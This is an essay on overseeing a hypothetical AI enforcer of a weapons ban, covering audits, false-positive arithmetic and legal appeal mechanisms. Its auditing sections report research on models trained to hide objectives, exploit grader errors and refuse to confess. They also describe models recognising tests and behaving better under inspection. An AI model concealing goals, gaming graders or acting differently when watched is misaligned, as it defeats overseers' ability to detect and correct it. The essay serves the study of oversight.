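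AI reasoning may keep getting harder to read for reasons unrelated to concealment. Astra reportedly uses "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expect other companies to take the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

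Kroll and colleagues observe that choosing a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one is available, is a design decision. A government that commissioned an enforcer wouldn't have to leave that decision to the market. Its legislature could make readable reasoning a condition of purchase, though it might have to accept a less capable enforcer in return.

### Searching for a hidden objective

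An enforcer could give a plausible reason for every flag and still pursue an unauthorised aim, such as leniency towards laboratories in the country that built it. An overseer who reran single files would discover this only if they already suspected it and knew which fact to change.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such an aim. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in AI training would score highly, including exploiting the graders' known errors. One supposed error was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

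Three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but the result suggests that an overseer should insist on access to the training data as well as the model. An enforcer's training data would include intelligence files, which an agency would be especially reluctant to hand over.

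Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to generate varied opening text for the target to continue, the figure rose to 58 per cent.

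Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. When it had learned from documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. When it had learned from examples, the gains were modest and largely disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training models not to confess. An enforcer would probably learn much of its work from examples, so the weaker results are more relevant.

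Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did worse than the best methods that only prompted it. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, but the investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model that had no tool for searching the training data and often failed to use good evidence. Human experts might have done better with the same tools. But the scoring was generous. A real auditor who produced ten theories about an enforcer wouldn't know which one was right, or whether there was anything to find.

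### Inspections that the system can recognise

A model has "evaluation awareness" if it can tell a test from real use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. Kroll and colleagues note that a program can change its behaviour depending on the time, the files on the computer or the hardware it runs on. A system that learns from data might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

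Recognizing a test is harmless unless the model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. In that case, a good inspection result is evidence only of how it behaves during inspections. An enforcer would be unusually well placed to notice an inspection. Given a file about an invented student, it could look for her tax records, her old school and her phone, and find that she didn't exist. Counterfactual reruns have a similar weakness, because a nationality edited for the test may not match the original passport number. The enforcer might respond to the mismatch or to being tested, and the overseer couldn't easily tell which.

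Cutting the saved copy off from live data would stop it from looking anyone up. The overseer could also replay real, unedited cases among the altered ones. If the copy flagged fewer people in those cases than the enforcer originally had, with the same files and settings, the overseer would know that something about the inspection had changed its behaviour. This test wouldn't catch a system that treated only the altered files differently, so the alterations would need to be thorough enough to look real.

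The most realistic inspection would use real people who placed real orders and took real flights, much as regulators send undercover shoppers to test a business. This would be risky for a weapons ban, because the volunteers would have to imitate the early stages of banned work, and the enforcer might seal a working laboratory before anyone could stop it.

### Is an AI easier to question than an official?

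Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is much more hopeful. He argues that American government has faced the same dilemma since the 1880s, when it created expert agencies to regulate the railways. Government needs expertise to handle new technology, but expertise makes its decisions hard for courts and legislators to follow. Because judges couldn't assess the experts' reasoning, they checked the experts' paperwork. Caputo thinks AI could ease this problem by making government more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could understand its decisions with the resources they have.

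Part of his case is a fair comparison with people. Psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements, so an officer's written reasons for detaining the student might be no more faithful than a model's. But an AI is "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". Researchers might eventually be able to use the activity inside the model to detect that a stated reason was a pretext.

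The evidence on reruns supports him. An overseer can copy an AI, question it thousands of times and change one fact at a time, none of which is possible with a human official. A flaw found in one case can also be corrected for everyone, but the enforcer repeats it everywhere until someone finds it.

Results so far fall well short of Caputo's hopes for looking inside the model. *AuditBench* gave its investigator several tools for this, and two of them, including one that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts, provided little benefit. An overseer could inspect every number in a model without understanding what the numbers mean. Caputo largely accepts this, writing that people cannot at present interpret the internal patterns where a frontier AI's reasons would be found, and he treats inspecting those patterns as a speculative addition to his main proposals. He also recognises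 that AI systems produce plausible explanations that didn't drive the decision, and he would test such explanations against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

Under his nearer-term proposals, which don't depend on interpreting a model's internal workings, agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each important system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes. An update that materially altered the system's decisions would count as a change in the rule it applied, and would require a public process. For an enforcer, that could mean running a fixed set of old cases after every update and reporting which flags had changed. Otherwise, overseers would have little warning that a retrained system had begun to treat foreign students differently.

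Caputo then proposes "deference to audit", under which a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a defined audit regime with independent verification. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, which the dossier would help them find. This may suit a benefits agency, whose claimants can see much of the record, but the student would have to find the flaw from a cell, in a largely secret dossier. The presumption would also rest on audits that, on current evidence, can easily miss deliberately planted behaviour.

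Caputo's test of his own theory is whether the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If it doesn't, he says, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. Automated reruns could plausibly pass that test, since each extra rerun costs little. The search for hidden objectives hasn't passed it yet. A court could reasonably accept a sound audit as evidence that the enforcer was generally fit for use, and still order a rerun of the student's own file before allowing anyone to hold her for three weeks.

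## How many people would be wrongly flagged?

A court could learn from a rerun of the student's file whether the enforcer was wrong about her, but not how many other innocent people it had flagged. That number matters most when compared with the base rate, the share of the watched population that is breaking the ban. When almost nobody is breaking it, even a very accurate system flags far more innocent people than guilty ones.

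### A worked example

The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the enforcer watches all 8 billion people in the world, and one in 10 million, or 800 people, is plotting to build a banned weapon. Suppose also that it detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000.

The enforcer then flags 792 plotters. Nearly all of the 8 billion are innocent, so it also flags about 80,000 innocent people. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are plotters. An official could truthfully tell a judge that the system catches 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99.999 per cent of innocent people, and the judge might easily conclude, wrongly, that anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty.

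The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 792 | 80,000 | 1% |
| It detects every plotter | 800 | 80,000 | 1% |
| It detects half of the plotters | 400 | 80,000 | 0.5% |
| It wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 | 792 | 800,000 | 0.1% |
| It wrongly flags one in a million | 792 | 8,000 | 9% |
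| It wrongly flags one in 10 million | 792 | 800 | 50% |
| One person in a million is a plotter | 7,920 | 80,000 | 9% |
| Three people in 100 million are plotters | 238 | 80,000 | 0.3% |

Lowering the rate of wrongful flags greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, but better detection hardly changes it. The last two rows use base rates from the literature, though neither counts people preparing weapons of mass destruction. One in a million is Bostrom's lower bound for people whom punishment wouldn't deter. The other rate comes from *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021), which estimates that about 3 per 100 million people in the West become global jihadist terrorists each year. It concludes that any attempt to detect them from imperfect indicators will produce many false positives.

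*Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2006) calculates a similar result for American mass surveillance. It assumes 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a 40 per cent chance of detecting each one, and one wrongful identification per 10,000 innocent people. On those figures, the system would identify 400 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people, so 1.3 per cent of its identifications would be correct.

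Watching fewer people might not reduce the number of wrongful flags. Suppose the enforcer watched only 10 million people who work with relevant materials, and half of the plotters were among them. If the innocent people in this group were no more likely to be flagged than anyone else, the enforcer would flag 396 plotters and only about 100 innocent people. But biologists' ordinary work looks much more like banned work than most people's does. If all 80,000 wrongful flags in the original example fell on these 10 million people, one in every 125 of them would be wrongly flagged. Watching only this group would then spare everyone else the surveillance, but the number of wrongful flags would stay the same.

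The false-flag rate also needs a time period. If the enforcer reassessed everyone daily and made fresh mistakes each time, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 29 million wrongful flags a year. But it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would affect fewer people but harm each of them more.

### Would a hundred innocents per plotter be acceptable?

In the worked example, the enforcer flags about 101 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom considers almost the same ratio in an alternative history where anyone can make a nuclear bomb. He thinks that after a few great cities were ruined, a frightened public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't endorse the policy. He adds in a note that people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might wear his surveillance tag instead of going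 to prison. He also thinks that without evidence of danger as clear as ruined cities, the political will for strong preventive action may never appear.

An enforcer meant to prevent the first attack would need a rule before any city was in ruins. One candidate is to compare expected harms. Let *p* be the probability that a person is guilty, *L* the loss that intervening would prevent if they are, and *C* the harm to them if they are innocent. The rule is to intervene when:

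*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Equivalently, *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*). For ordinary crimes, the rule can be quite protective. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, *C* is ten times *L*, and the threshold is about 91 per cent.

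With weapons of mass destruction, the same rule protects almost nobody. Suppose that *L* is a million deaths and *C* is a thousandth of a death. This value of *C* is reasonable for the student's detention if it counts only her lost time, since three weeks is about a thousandth of the 58 years she might have left to live. The threshold is then about one in a billion. The base rate in the worked example is one in 10 million, a hundred times higher, so the rule would permit detaining everyone, even if the enforcer knew nothing about them. A clean result from the enforcer would hardly help, because the eight plotters it missed would be among almost 8 billion unflagged people. Each unflagged person would therefore have about a one-in-a-billion chance of being a plotter, which is roughly the threshold.

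One could resist this conclusion by questioning *L*. Many plotters would fail, and the police would catch others. If only one in a thousand would otherwise go on to kill a million people, *L* is 1,000 expected deaths per plotter, and the threshold rises to one in a million. The rule would then no longer permit detaining people at random, but it would still permit detaining the student, whose score was 1.3 per cent, unless *L* was below about a thirteenth of a death. Whoever chooses *L* can therefore change the result greatly, and the enforcer's operators would have a motive to choose a high number.

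A legislature could instead give everyone a right not to be detained below a fixed probability of guilt, however large *L* is. This might sacrifice a million lives to spare one person three weeks in a cell, and many philosophers who believe in rights accept that rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. But an enforcer of a weapons ban would claim that enough lives were at stake in every case, so an exception for catastrophes would leave little of the right. If every flag in the worked example carried the same 1 per cent probability of guilt, a 5 per cent minimum would prevent all 80,000 wrongful detentions, but also all 792 correct ones.

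Another reply is that *C* grows with the number of people detained. Locking up 80,000 scientists would close laboratories that make vaccines, and others might hide their work or stop reporting accidents. Locking up everyone would leave nobody to grow food. So even someone who cares only about total harm has reason to oppose detaining the whole population. This argument gives a much weaker reason not to detain the student, because adding one person to 80,000 barely changes the total harm.

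Milder first interventions would help her more. Suppose the enforcer first bars flagged people from dangerous equipment, as Bostrom suggests for people under weak suspicion, then checks each case by calling a supervisor or inspecting the laboratory. If the check clears 99 per cent of the innocent people and 1 per cent of the plotters, about 800 innocent people and 784 plotters remain under suspicion. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, provided the check doesn't repeat the mistakes behind the original flag.

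But a milder step wouldn't be enough if the expected-harm rule still determined who was detained. If the check cleared the student, the probability that she was a plotter would fall from 1.3 per cent to about one in 7,500. That is still far above a threshold of one in a billion, or even one in a million, so she would still be detained under the rule. The law would need to require the milder step and set a minimum probability for detention. That minimum is much easier to accept when the enforcer can do something useful about people below it.

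### Benefit systems that accused innocent people

Governments have already used automated systems to accuse people of wrongdoing on a large scale, mostly over welfare payments. Michigan's unemployment agency began using one called MiDAS in October 2013. According to the complaint described in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (US District Court, Eastern District of Michigan), MiDAS took the pay an employer reported for a quarter and spread it evenly over every week. Someone who worked for four weeks and then honestly claimed benefits for the remaining nine would appear to have hidden nine weeks of pay. MiDAS sent such people a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as deliberate fraud. The penalty was four times the benefits paid, on top of repayment.

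The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

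In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. MiDAS had often misclassified a real overpayment as fraud. An enforcer could easily make the same mistake about the student, whose orders and flights were all real. Averaged wages were another major cause, accounting for 72 per cent of one batch of 6,872 reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had been involved in every case in that batch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a fault in importing data, which often led the system to accuse people on the basis of incomplete information.

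Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, after 22 months, and took two more years to finish the review. A court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only about 3,000 people shared it, partly because the state's supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims, because no earlier case had clearly established that their procedures were unlawful. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court's opinion on FindLaw, notes that the four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices before they lost any money.

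Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) made nearly the same arithmetic mistake. It averaged people's income from tax records to work out how much welfare they should have received each fortnight. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly reported no income. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that the government cancelled and refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. A royal commission found that officials had gone ahead with the scheme despite knowing it was unlawful. It also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A judge approved a further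 settlement in June 2026. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Robodebt needed no sophisticated AI, and anyone could have checked its averaging by hand. It also applied the same rule to everyone, which is part of what Kroll and colleagues ask of an accountable system. One faulty rule can misjudge everyone with the same pattern of work at once, whereas the worked example treats wrongful flags as isolated, random errors. Robodebt affected about one Australian in 57, so the example's rate of one in 100,000 looks optimistic.

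The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more human judgement. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud. It often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small error such as a missing signature, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases helped select applications for staff to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state was still compensating parents years later.

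### How a weapons ban differs

Benefit errors are common, while plots to build weapons of mass destruction are extremely rare. About 15 per cent of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone survived review, compared with 1 per cent of the flags in the worked example. An enforcer could therefore have much better software than Michigan's and still be wrong about a larger share of the people it accused.

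A missed plot would also do far more harm than a missed overpayment. That is a good reason to accept more wrongful flags when the response is mild, but a weaker one when the response is detention, which nobody can undo. The benefit systems sent demands that people could compare and take to a lawyer, whereas many people flagged by an enforcer might never find out.

Proving a mistake would also be harder. Weekly pay records could show years later that MiDAS had been wrong, but there would be no record of what the student would have done if the enforcer had left her alone. The enforcer's operators could count her detention as a success as long as no weapon ever appeared.

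An overseer could still estimate the number of wrongful flags without knowing who was innocent. If there are at most 800 plotters, 80,792 flags must include at least 79,992 wrongful ones. The operators might reply that plotters are more common than anyone thought. To test this, the overseer could choose flagged people at random, leave them free, and watch them closely for a year. In the worked example, a sample of 500 would include about five plotters, so a government would probably agree to the test only if the enforcer also kept all 500 away from dangerous equipment.

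## How could a wrongly flagged person find out and appeal?

An estimate that the enforcer had wrongly flagged at least 79,992 people wouldn't get any of them out of a cell. Each of them would still have to convince someone with the power to release them that their own flag was a mistake. For that, the biology student would need:

- notice that the enforcer had flagged her;
- enough of the reasons to answer them;
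- a judge who doesn't answer to the enforcer's operators;
- help with evidence she may not see;
- interim relief, such as release under a milder restriction until the judge decides;
- correction of the record everywhere anyone has copied it;
- compensation.

Governments already run several appeal systems for people they accuse on secret evidence. Each provides some of these things and leaves out others.

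### Freezing first, hearing later

The UN's list of people linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State is probably the closest precedent for an asset freeze by a worldwide enforcer. A committee of the Security Council's fifteen members decides whom to list, and every state must then freeze those people's money and stop them from travelling. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union froze his assets to comply, without showing him any evidence.

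Kadi sued, and in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision. The judges accepted that nobody could warn him in advance, because he might have moved the money, but they said the EU should have given him the reasons soon afterwards so that he could answer them. They annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure. The European Commission then sent him the UN's short summary of reasons, considered his reply, and froze his assets again.

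The court's final judgment in 2013 went further by requiring judges to check for themselves whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. If the authorities won't show the judges their evidence, the judges have to decide without it. Kadi had answered the allegations in detail. The court found that one allegation was too vague and that the authorities had produced no evidence to support the others. By then the UN had removed him from its list, almost eleven years after adding him.

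Pressure from cases like Kadi's led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson in 2009. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner, and recommends whether the committee should keep the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep the listing or one refers the case to the full Security Council. In May 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson said the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

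By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole procedure and granted 72 of them, about 69 per cent, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). That is strong evidence that independent review can get people off a security list. But the Ombudsperson asks only whether there are grounds for the listing today, so the figure doesn't show that 69 per cent of the listings were mistakes. The Office's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) says that this is not a review of the original decision, but also that petitioners had no due process when they were listed. A person can therefore win without anyone admitting that the listing was wrong, which makes it harder to claim compensation.

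Notice to listed people is also weak. The UN must tell the person's government within three working days, as the Charity and Security Network explains, and publishes a summary of the reasons, but it relies on that government to tell the person. The Ombudsperson has found that many listed people don't know about the procedure and thinks this may explain why so few apply.

Those who do apply wait a long time. Lionel Dumont's petition reached the committee in December 2023. The committee removed him in February 2025, 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the case, and he received formal notice 26 days later. In three recent refusals, by contrast, the committee decided on the day of the presentation. The people who wait the 60 days are therefore those the Ombudsperson believes should come off the list. In an enforcer's appeal system, release should take effect at once unless the operators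 persuade a judge to delay it.

Since June 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's full report, which is much better than the summary they used to get. But the report arrives with the decision, and according to the office's page *For Future Petitioners*, nobody can appeal. A petitioner can only apply again with additional information.

The Ombudsperson also depends on governments' cooperation and the UN's budget. Seven states did not respond in the two cases the office completed in mid-2024. In a later case, the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, had to cancel an interview because the UN couldn't pay for his travel, and the case took two months longer. His contract depended on budget approval. He resigned effective October 2025, though the office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

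For a weapons ban, the most important limit may be that the Ombudsperson covers only this one list. The United Nations explains that people on any other UN sanctions list must apply through an office called the Focal Point. So someone sanctioned for helping North Korea build nuclear weapons cannot go to the Ombudsperson.

### Getting off the No Fly List

People often discover at an airport that they are on the American No Fly List, as the student discovered her flag. The Department of Homeland Security runs a redress programme for them. Until 2014, it reviewed each complaint and sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list. That year, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated the due process rights of thirteen travellers and ordered the government to give them notice and reasons they could respond to. The government then told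 seven of them that they were not on the list.

Under the revised programme, American citizens and permanent residents can find out whether they are on the list. They can also ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, but the government may shorten or withhold it for security. Some of the same travellers argued that they needed the full reasons, the evidence and a hearing with witnesses, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019. If the student were a foreigner on a visa, she wouldn't be entitled even to the summary.

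The government can also try to end a case by removing the person from the list. According to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government had put him on the list because of his race, national origin and religious beliefs. The government removed him in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss his case as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list based on the "currently available information". The declaration didn't disclose why the government had listed him, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2024).

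The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it won't happen again. Otherwise the government could take Fikre off the list, wait for the dismissal, and put him back on. According to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*, the government had warned that keeping such cases alive could force it to disclose classified information, but this did not persuade the court. In August 2025 another appeals court relied on a Supreme Court ruling of this kind to revive a former airman's claim, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

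An enforcer's operators would be tempted to use the same tactic. They could release the student the day before her hearing and promise not to detain her again based on current information. But she would create new information the next time a supplier ran out of stock and she ordered from another one. A court should therefore be able to rule on the pattern that produced the flag even after her release. The *Fikre* ruling only partly helps with this, because the court called its judgment provisional and left the government free to show later that the case was moot.

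### Answering evidence you can't see

Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates in some security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person who may not see it. An advocate can talk to the person freely before reading the secret file. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person, and the government can object.

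This rule could easily keep the student in detention. When she first meets her advocate, she doesn't know that the second supplier order matters, so she doesn't mention that the first supplier had run out. The advocate then reads the file and sees that the order looks suspicious, but can't ask her the one question that would resolve it.

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights tried to reduce this problem. The case concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The judges held that a special advocate is useful only if detainees know enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. An allegation that a man had bought particular equipment, or met a named suspect at a particular place and time, could be specific enough. A general claim that he belonged to an extremist group was not enough if the decisive evidence was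 secret.

Britain's highest court applied the European ruling a few months later in *AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. It held that the government must disclose the gist of its allegations, however strong its secret evidence. The judges rejected the government's best argument, that disclosure makes no difference when the evidence is overwhelming, because a case can look unanswerable until the accused person answers it. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, but felt bound to follow it. Ministers later dropped some orders rather than disclose the gist.

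That choice would be much harder under a weapons ban. The enforcer's operators would say that either disclosing the gist or letting the suspect go could kill a million people. The number of gists could also be a problem. Britain put only 52 people under control orders, so a few gists revealed little about its methods. If 80,000 flagged people each received one, real plotters could collect them and work out which combinations to avoid.

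A legislature could limit this leak by requiring the operators to disclose the facts about the person but not how the system weighs them. The student would learn that the enforcer had relied on two orders, a machine booking and two flights. The legislature could also require a gist only for serious interventions. British law already varies with what is at stake. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to a gist in his discrimination claim. Some methods would still leak, but that seems acceptable if it avoids locking people up for reasons they can't answer.

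In 2011 most of the special advocates told the government that the system's secret hearings were inherently unfair. They complained that they received material late, had no practical way to call their own witnesses, and rarely asked permission to speak to the person because the request could reveal their strategy to the government. Few lawyers could test a flag produced by software, so an advocate in an enforcer case would also need a cleared technical expert and the right to run the student's file through the software again.

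### European rights against automated decisions

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a system similar to a small-scale enforcer. Under an EU law, police units run airline booking data through automated checks to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. When staff reviewed the people flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six turned out to be false matches. The court required staff to check every match individually before anyone acts on it. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because a passenger can't effectively challenge a match if nobody can say why the program made it.

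The judges added that a court hearing such a challenge must be able to examine the evidence, the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must also be able to see them, unless this would threaten state security. An enforcer that learned from each new case would break the rule against self-learning, and the security exception would hide most of its workings from the student.

European data protection law gives broader rights, at least on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide suitable safeguards. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself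 counts as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So a government couldn't escape Article 22 merely by adding an officer who always followed the enforcer's flag.

In a 2025 case, a phone operator had refused a woman a contract that cost about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, found her creditworthiness too low. The court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how it had used them to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. An overseer could do essentially the same with a counterfactual rerun of the student's file. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could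 see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, but it doesn't include a right to have the decision changed.

Most of this would not apply in the student's case. The GDPR doesn't cover national security work. Police work falls under a separate directive, which permits automated decisions if a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Even where the GDPR applies, Article 23 lets governments restrict its rights by law to protect security. Other laws can make exceptions to the AI Act's right, and the Act's security exclusion would probably cover the enforcer anyway. The student might have better luck against a private company. If a supplier closed her account because of the flag, she could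 ask it for an explanation, though a security law might forbid it to answer.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that audits and good design aren't enough and that individuals need a right to contest AI decisions. They compare versions of this right by whether the law sets exact rules or a loose standard, and whether it provides only a procedure or also defines when the person should win. The GDPR's right to contest is a loose standard. It leaves most of the procedure to the organisation that made the decision, which has little reason to make complaining easy.

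American credit card law, one of their comparisons, is much more exact. Cardholders can dispute a charge in writing within 60 days. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, and can't try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime. This interim relief is automatic, whereas Kadi's assets stayed frozen even after a court had ruled in his favour.

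The standard for winning an appeal matters just as much to the student. Her score was over the threshold, so if she had a right only to a fair procedure, a careful judge could confirm that the enforcer had applied its rule correctly and send her back to her cell. A law that set a minimum probability for detention could prevent that.

### People who never learn they were flagged

Someone the enforcer secretly flags and watches for three years might notice only that their visa applications take longer than they used to. Katyal warns that people can live under biased decisions by automated systems and never realise it. American courts add to the problem by requiring people to show they have been harmed. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government would certainly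 intercept their messages.

Delayed notice is one remedy. German law requires the intelligence services to tell people about certain interceptions once this would no longer endanger the purpose of the interception. If the services haven't done so within twelve months of the end of the surveillance, they need an independent commission's approval to wait longer. After five years, the commission can decide unanimously that the person need never be told. But an enforcer's surveillance might never end, so the twelve months would have to start when the person is flagged. The agency would also often have a good argument for withholding notice, because notifying a real plotter would warn them to be more careful.

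Review can also happen automatically, without a complaint. In Britain, a judge must normally approve the measures that replaced control orders before they take effect, and a full court review follows unless the suspect asks to drop it. This protects people who lack the money, lawyer or confidence to appeal, but the review can still become a formality if nobody argues for them. On 21 May 2026 the UN committee removed from its sanctions list an Al-Qaida operative whom a drone had reportedly killed in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). The committee had finished reviewing his entry in November 2021, nine years after his reported death, and kept it. A committee may have reasons to keep a dead man's money frozen, such as uncertainty about who would inherit it. Still, periodic reviews of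 living people's flags should include a special advocate whose job is to argue against each flag.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal offers a third route for complaints. Anyone who believes that the intelligence agencies have spied on them can complain free of charge and without a lawyer. They need only show that their situation puts them at risk of surveillance, not prove that it happened. A biologist could easily show this under a weapons ban. The tribunal often settles legal questions in public by assuming that the surveillance took place. It can quash warrants, order agencies to destroy data, and award compensation.

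A person whose complaint fails usually learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour, which can mean that the agencies spied on them lawfully or not at all. This stops a plotter from using a complaint to find out whether the enforcer is watching, but it also leaves an innocent person unable to check the result. In June 2015 the tribunal announced that the British agency GCHQ had unlawfully kept the communications of an Egyptian human rights group. It had named the wrong organisation, which the complainants had no way to discover themselves, and about ten days later it said that the victim was Amnesty International.

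Automatic review seems the best starting point for an enforcer, because it is the only one of these remedies that works even if the person suspects nothing and the agency is unwilling to write to them. Delayed notice would then show whether the reviews were any good, since people who eventually saw their files could say what the reviewers had missed. A complaints tribunal would mostly help people like the student's colleagues, who know the enforcer sealed their laboratory and can guess it had been watching them too.

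### Correcting the copies and paying for the harm

Winning an appeal may do little good if other agencies keep the old accusation. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, and held her for about two hours. An FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. The government let her fly home the next day, then revoked her visa. A federal judge ordered the government to correct the error in all its lists and records only in 2014, after a trial. He compared the spread of such information through government databases to a bad credit report that never goes away.

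A wrong flag is harder to correct once another country has a copy. Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, and in 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian inquiry cleared him in 2006. Canada apologised and paid him C$10.5 million, but the United States kept him on its watchlist.

An enforcer should therefore record everyone who is sent a flag, send each of them the correction, and require them to confirm it. The append-only log would keep the original entry, so the correction would have to be a new entry that appears whenever anyone looks up the old one. The operators would also need to remove the student's case from any training data that uses flagged people as examples of suspicious behaviour, or relabel it as a mistake. Otherwise, the next version of the enforcer might learn from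 her detention to flag people like her.

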